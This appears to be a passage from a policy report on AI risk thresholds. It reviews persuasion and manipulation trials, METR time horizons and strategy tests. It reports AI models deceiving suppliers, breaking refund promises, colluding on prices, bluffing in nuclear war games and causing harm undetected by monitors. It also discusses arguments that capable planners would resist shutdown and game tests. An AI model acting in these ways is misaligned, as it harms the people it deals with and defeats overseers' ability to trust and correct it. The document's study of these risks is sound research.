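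Some dangerous systems will never come near a compute threshold. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) cite the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of parameters, running on small, cheap computers. They conclude that compute thresholds miss harmful systems and catch harmless ones. But their examples are narrow military tools, which rules on general-purpose models would not cover, however those rules measured danger. Their argument is much stronger against using compute to control AI weapons than against using it to decide which chatbots to test for hacking ability.

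Lowering the threshold brings in more models, and the number is already growing fast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations. Of these, only xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The projection includes only publicly known models and counts all versions built on one training run as one model, so a regulator might have to deal with more.

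If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold each year, a regulator who wants to cover every model with that ability has to lower a threshold of 10^26 to 10^23 within three years. At least 324 models were probably already above 10^23 in May 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible future in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Regulators could not find such a model by monitoring large computing clusters.

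## Manipulating people: tests and results

Manipulation is harder to test than hacking. A tester can check whether a model has broken into a simulated company network without recruiting human subjects, but manipulation succeeds only if somebody changes their mind or does something they otherwise would not have done. Researchers have therefore paid tens of thousands of people to talk to models. In text conversations with strangers, current models are more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. It is much less clear whether models can manipulate people severely enough to justify restricting the models.

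### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them weigh these for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

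An investment adviser who compares two funds' fees for a customer is persuading her. If he plays on her fear of becoming a burden to her children, he is manipulating her, even if everything he says is true. If he adds that the offer closes tonight when it doesn't, he is also deceiving her.

By this definition, manipulation always does some harm because it disregards people's right to decide for themselves, and it may also leave them worse off. Most trials can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. If someone's agreement rises by ten points after a conversation, researchers can't tell from the rating alone whether evidence or pressure caused the change.

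### How the tests work

The usual design is a randomised trial. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. The researchers then assign some of them at random to a model with instructions to persuade them, and the rest to a control group, which might chat with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the first group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The effect is

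52 − 43 = 9 percentage points

The first group's rating rose by 12 points, but it would probably have risen by 3 without any persuasion, judging by the control group. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so the 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

Ticking a box on a survey commits people to nothing, so some researchers also measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a payment. Others compare models with paid human persuaders. This comparison comes closest to measuring uplift, since a campaign that couldn't use AI would hire people.

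Having a second model play the target is cheaper than testing on people, and it lets testers try tactics that would be unethical to use on them. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models this way, with OpenAI's GPT-4o both playing the human user and judging the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. The lab has since had newer models try to persuade other models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest reasoning models are much better at this than earlier ones.

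A model that plays a voter may be easier or harder to persuade than a real voter. It can also change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they tested used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

Standard question sets have a different weakness, because they test how a model responds to harmful requests and can't show whether its answers would change anyone's mind. On the public scoreboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, seven of nine developers get their lowest safety score for manipulation. Anthropic scores highest, with 59.8 out of 100, and Mistral lowest, with 26.7. Emmerson and colleagues reword each question to stop models from relying on memory. A human checker found that the reworded manipulation questions kept their original meaning less reliably than those on the other three risks, so the manipulation scores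 are probably the least trustworthy of the four.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of trials is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models' size, post-training and instructions, and how much information each model was given about the participant.

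| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |

Model size mattered, but less than many people had feared. Ten times the compute added 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, a larger model. In earlier work on single political messages, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that size helped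 less, so a conversation may give large models more chance to use their advantage.

Post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than size does. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a hundred times more compute to add 3.2 points.

They also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

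This weakens the case for compute thresholds. By the usual formula, Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not small. A group copying the method would need a capable model to choose the replies, and tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the group had measured before and after.

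Personal data helped much less than common worries about AI and elections suggest. Some models were given a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on nine further facts about each person, such as age and party, but the gain was never more than one point. Other researchers have found larger effects. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4 and found the model more persuasive when it had personal data about its opponent. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Matz and colleagues that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked better than generic ones, and suggest that different ways of personalising a message may explain some of the difference between results.

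Telling models to provide information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some tactics from psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the instruction to persuade.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found 81% accurate. They used an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially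 disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

However, false claims don't seem to be why the models persuade people. When the researchers instructed one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. This is a problem for regulators, because a campaign could mislead voters with a model instructed only to be informative, even if nobody involved intended to deceive them.

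### AI against paid persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled people, which the 2025 trials did not do. It reports four trials, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the first three trials, the conversations were about British policy and typically lasted 14 minutes.

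| Persuaders | Number | Effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the second trial, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. No human persuader's estimated effect was as large as the models' average.

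The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. A company that runs a chatbot could in principle use such limits as a safeguard for political conversations, but they wouldn't constrain a campaign that runs its own model.

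Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their suspicion that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. A safeguard that relies on users to spot errors would therefore probably fail.

In the fourth trial, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that models can change behaviour as well as survey answers. But people give away a few pence of an unexpected bonus much more easily than their savings, and the trial provides little evidence about how they would vote.

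The comparison with human persuaders also understates uplift because it leaves out cost. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A model can write its side of the same conversation for pennies and talk to thousands of people at once.

### When a model has instructions to manipulate

Most of this evidence is about argument, but Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers invented the funds and supplements so that nobody could come to real harm.

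The researchers assigned participants to three groups. In two of them, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics in one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards they measured whether participants' beliefs had grown stronger or switched sides, and whether participants would sign a petition, ask for advice or give up part of a bonus.

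Akbulut and colleagues compare the groups by *odds ratio*. In an invented example, a third of the people who talked to the model switch sides, so their odds of switching are 1 to 2. A fifth of the people who read the cards switch, so their odds are 1 to 4. The odds ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards.

In the conversations about public policy, the model with manipulative instructions used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies. The version without those instructions did so in 8.8%. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly. In the investment task, manipulative instructions made the model more effective on one measure, strengthening a belief that the participant already held. They also led more people to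 switch supplements.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. For instance, a model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The effects on what people did with money were mixed too. People who talked to either version of the model were more likely to stake a bonus on their investment plan, but the model made no significant difference to donations for a political cause or payments for a supplement. Results also varied by country, most clearly between India and the other two, Britain and the United States, so British and American trials are a poor guide to what a model could do elsewhere.

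A developer who counts manipulative tactics in a model's replies learns about its propensity to manipulate, but little about its effect on people. A capability threshold for manipulation is also hard to define, because if plain argument often works as well as pressure, a test of how far a model can shift opinion will mostly measure ordinary persuasive skill.

### From a survey to an election

A shift in opinion measured by a survey may not last or reach many people. Both papers on political persuasion include this caveat. The researchers paid their participants, and few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

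The effects also fade. A group of 2,782 people from the later trials rated the same issues again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversations.

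A campaign's effect on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is. If 2% of voters complete a conversation and move by an average of 12.9 points, average opinion across the whole electorate moves by 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points. The effect that remained after ten months would move it by only 0.04 points. People can also change their view of one policy without changing their vote.

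But a campaign can hold its conversations shortly before an election. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a conversation in the final week would presumably retain more of its effect on polling day. A small shift can decide a very close race, and a campaign would concentrate on such races. The 2026 paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with voters.

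Another reply is that the trials tested the wrong kind of contact, because they brought strangers together for a few minutes, whereas people may talk to a companion chatbot every night for months. The chatbot could learn what frightens them, wait for a bad week, and try to persuade them gradually. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the persuasive effect. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship or romance either.

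The argument is plausible, but the trials provide no evidence for or against it. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year might trust it more, or might have noticed enough mistakes to discount its opinions. An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers test this directly by manipulating lonely people for six months. Better evidence may have to come from companies' records of real use, or from long trials in which the model argues for something harmless.

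### Why OpenAI and Google disagree

Developers assess the risk differently. In its first safety framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. It removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025.

OpenAI's updated framework covers an ability only if the harm it could do is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it moved the risk to its limits on political use, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

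Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the new approach to persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered the coverage of persuasion a strength of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

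Persuasion is clearly measurable, so OpenAI's case must rest on the other criteria, presumably on whether the harm is severe and immediate or irreversible. The September 2026 survey gives this case some support because it found that the effects of persuasion fade, though OpenAI made its decision long before those results were available. However, harm can outlast a change of opinion. A government elected because of a false claim stays in office for years, even if voters forget the claim within months.

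By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold would apply to models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company also developed new tests with human participants. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of the four risk areas the framework covers.

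Google is still cautious about its manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) called it "exploratory" in March and said it concerns direct conversations between people and AI, which leaves out posts or scripts that a model writes for somebody else to use. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, with CBRN and cyberattack. It also introduces lower thresholds that catch some risks earlier, but not for manipulation.

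When deciding whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, Google may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, because one more would then add little risk. For persuasion, this could justify almost any release. The human persuaders in the 2026 trials faced models from four companies, and a small open model with the right training can match an older leading model.

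OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, covers the same four risks as the EU code, including harmful manipulation. So OpenAI assesses manipulation for regulators but no longer tracks it under the framework that governs its own releases.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version of that framework was on the way, after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Because hacking prompted the rewrite, the new version may well still leave out persuasion.

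### Laws on manipulative uses

A law can ban manipulation without limiting how persuasive a model may be. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

Unlike the EU code's description of harmful manipulation, the ban can protect a single person, such as a pensioner whom a chatbot talks out of her savings by exploiting her age. A violation would be hard to prove because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. A trial can show that a model changes people's beliefs or small payments, but a regulator still has to show that serious harm is likely in real use.

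Article 5 is poorly suited to the kind of persuasion that worked best in the trials. The models in the 2026 trials made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. If a campaign's model did the same and got several wrong, voters would form false beliefs, but it would be hard to call the technique deliberately manipulative.

China instead regulates a type of service, namely public services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and offer sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and they took effect on 15 July. A December 2025 draft was broader. The final version excludes customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July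 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that China's rules for AI companion services respond to worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among children and older people. A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

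Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports extra protection for children, which bars services from producing content for them that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Providers that don't comply are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

The Chinese rules apply to the long relationships that the trials leave out. Officials can enforce them without measuring how persuasive a model is, because the duties depend on what the service offers and how many people use it. But an assistant that argues about politics with millions of people and does not offer emotional company would presumably fall outside these rules. China's earlier rules on generative AI would still apply to it, though IAPP says those mainly concern content, algorithms and data.

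## Strategic planning: tests and results

Strategic planning worries regulators because it lets a model combine separate skills into a campaign. A criminal gang that wants to attack a power company might already have tools that find software flaws, write convincing emails to staff and move through a network. Someone still has to decide which to use first, notice that the company has changed its passwords, and look for another way in. A model that can do this replaces the gang's most experienced member. It can also keep working towards a goal without further instructions, so the fear that a model will escape its operators' control depends heavily on this ability.

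No single test covers all of strategic planning. Researchers separately measure whether a model can finish a long task, beat other players, and predict events. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of persistence on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. (The geometric mean of 2, 4 and 8 hours is 4 hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length:

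P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Each time the length doubles, the odds of success fall by a factor of 2^b, where *b* is the slope.

Suppose a model has *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 0.6. For a one-hour task, (1/8)^0.6 is about 0.29, so even with an "eight-hour" horizon the model succeeds only about 1/1.29, or 78%, of the time. Its 80% horizon, where (t/8)^0.6 equals 0.25, is about 48 minutes. On a 40-hour task it still succeeds about 28% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but a hospital would have to check the work of a system that unreliable.

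The curve gives this model a 47% chance of completing a single ten-hour task. If it had to complete ten separate one-hour tasks in a row, and its failures were independent, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. One reason for the difference is that a model can notice a mistake partway through a task and fix it. Another is that its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

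The two hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

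Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The human testers know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an expert could do on familiar code. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

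These tasks measure only part of what regulators mean by planning. Shevlane and colleagues' definition requires plans that work in unfamiliar settings and don't rely mainly on trial and error. A typical long METR task involves debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault. Trial and error works well for this, and the programmer has no opponent, whereas a model attacking a power company would face security staff who change their defences in response.

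### What the late-2026 figures mean

Time horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon measured as of early 2026, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

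METR published its latest update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for task length. Growth at that rate from 12 hours in late February would reach 40 hours around the end of August, so the figures are at least consistent.

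The error ranges are very wide. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra advises against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the model passes so much of the test that the remaining tasks can barely distinguish it from a better one. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November suite has longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the paper on that suite, still warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

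Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The rest rely on estimates. In a March note on sources of error, METR (2026) reports that none of the roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours. The kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length can therefore often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

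*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, examines how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR's method ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis, though it might change more if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, but a capability threshold set at, say, 40 hours would depend on the individual model's horizon.

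Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally impressive. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, comparing each task's estimated difficulty for the models with how long it took people. For tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the two were almost unrelated, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for a model than one that took a few minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

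This is a good reason not to trust the early part of the chart to show how fast ability grew. It matters less for today's models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes, because in the rest of the range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### From tests to real work

The disagreement about ordinary work is sharper. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. One projection, which converts scores on a general index of ability into time horizons, puts the best model's 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal 80% horizons at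 about 12 and 9 minutes.

Some of that gap comes from the projection. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would need a slope of about 3.4, far steeper than the 0.6 in the example. A slope of 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is still twenty times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam therefore seems right that the tests overstate the models' abilities, though probably not by a factor of 133.

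Naam discusses the objection that impossible requests may account for more of the gap. Suppose 15% of the jobs that employees give a model can't be done, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, the model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. A few impossible requests can therefore make the 80% horizon look very short. They affect the 50% horizon much less, and OpenAI's November report estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

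Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models real tasks from its office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Much of what the models lack seems to be judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

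This weakness matters for planning because a planner has to choose between courses of action long before seeing the results. Developers can train a model on coding problems by running its code and rewarding it if the code works. They have no similarly easy way to train it to decide whether to spend the next two months bribing an engineer or looking for a flaw in the firewall. A model with a week-long horizon on software may therefore be a much poorer strategist than one would infer from that figure.

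### Businesses, alliances and nuclear crises

Strategy tests add other players, who have aims of their own. The simplest put a model in charge of a business.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models a simulated vending machine and $500. A model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each decision is easy, but a run lasts for simulated months, so the test mainly measures whether the model stays coherent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs. In some of these, the model forgot orders or wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, and never recovered. One model decided that the daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

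Later models rarely fail like that. Andon Labs has since built a harder version that lasts a simulated year, with suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which it had told to do whatever it took to make the most money, ended the year with about $8,000 on average. The model promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, misled suppliers to get better prices, and, in a version with rival machines, arranged with its competitors to keep prices up. These tactics show some strategic skill and a propensity to use it dishonestly. The two are hard to separate in this test, since a more scrupulous model with the same skill would earn less.

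AI researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to test strategic planning. Seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe, negotiating in private and then revealing their moves at the same time. Players can't keep winning without allies, and nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

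Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a separate planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. Meta had tried to make Cicero largely honest, but a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues found games in which it made a promise to one player after agreeing with another to break that promise. The planning program could play only Diplomacy, so Cicero would not have met Shevlane and colleagues' requirement that the skill carry over to new settings. Today's general-purpose models can play strategic games without such a program, which makes their results more relevant to regulation even when they play worse.

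In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models bluffed, and they reasoned about what their opponents believed and whether their threats were credible.

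In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended crises but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A tester who ran only the open-ended version would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the cautious model.

The games are good evidence that general-purpose models can deceive an opponent and adapt to one, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do with real weapons. There were only twenty-one games, no lives were at stake, and people who play war games also escalate more readily than governments do. The models may have learned from decades of writing about nuclear strategy that war games escalate. Since reckless escalation isn't good strategy, the results suggest, if anything, that a model can be skilled at manoeuvring against an opponent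 and still be bad at judging which outcomes are worth having.

### Forecasting

A planner also has to predict what will happen. This is the easiest part to score, since testers can ask a model for the probability of a future event and later compare its answer with the outcome, which the model can't have memorised.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, covers a Metaculus comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had fallen from about 20 points in spring 2025 to a similarly small one by spring 2026.

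These results show that AI systems can now weigh evidence about the world roughly as well as experts do, but they are a limited measure of planning ability. A forecaster doesn't affect whether a central bank will raise interest rates, but a planner has to predict the effects of its own actions, including how people will react to being deceived or attacked. Nobody can score most of those predictions, because the planner takes only one of the possible actions and never learns what the others would have led to. Many of the bots also search the news and combine several forecasts, so a regulator can't attribute their scores to one model.

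Still, good forecasting makes long plans more feasible. A model that often misjudged what would happen next would have to abandon most of them, and such errors no longer seem to reliably limit what the best systems can do.

### The case for not building long-term planners

All these tests assume that the model is trying to show what it can do. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, argue that this assumption fails for the systems that matter most. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. Their argument has four steps:

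1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. An agent that developers train with rewards does best if it controls whatever delivers the reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent would work this out, and would therefore have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
3. No test can rule this out. If the test gives the agent a real chance to seize control, it may take it. If the test doesn't, the agent may recognise that and behave well.
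4. Since no test can show that such an agent is safe, regulators should not allow anyone to build one.

Good behaviour in a test is then no evidence of safety, because a safe agent and a patient, dangerous one would behave identically. Bad behaviour could still show that an agent is dangerous, but no test could show that it is safe. A developer could therefore never get a licence for this kind of system if the licence required proof of safety.

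Regulators would also need to identify these agents before anyone finishes building them. Cohen and colleagues would treat an agent as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources to make the dangerous abilities possible. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that their proposal doesn't specify how much is enough, and that training compute is the only specific measure it suggests. This is a gap because developers now add a lot of ability through reasoning training and longer thinking.

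The first two steps are also open to dispute. They describe an agent that pursues one goal over a long period, and a model might plan very well without doing so. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models separately for harmful motives, ability to do harm and evading monitors, then multiplies the three scores. A model with no harmful motives would score zero however well it planned. The combined score predicted fairly well how often the models caused harm undetected in simulated long tasks (correlation 0.84). GPT-5.2 did so less often than Gemini 3 Pro, though the two were about equally capable.

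So ability alone doesn't determine how models behave today, and a ban on all capable planners would also catch the better-behaved ones. But the study can't answer the third step, because Huang and colleagues used one set of tests to predict the results of another. A model that recognised both as tests could do well on both and still be dangerous, and the correlation would not reveal it. A developer would need some other kind of evidence to clear a model, perhaps from inspecting how it works inside.

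The most practical objection is that useful assistants need the same ability. Somebody who asks a model to organise a hospital's move to a new building wants it to plan months ahead, deal with unreliable suppliers, and carry on without asking about every detail. Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit something very close to this.

They have a partial answer, because their definition excludes systems that merely imitate people. A model that had learned to plan by copying human project managers would be allowed, however long its plans. In 2024 this exempted most of what chatbots did. It exempts much less now because developers routinely improve their models with reinforcement learning, the kind of training the argument is about.

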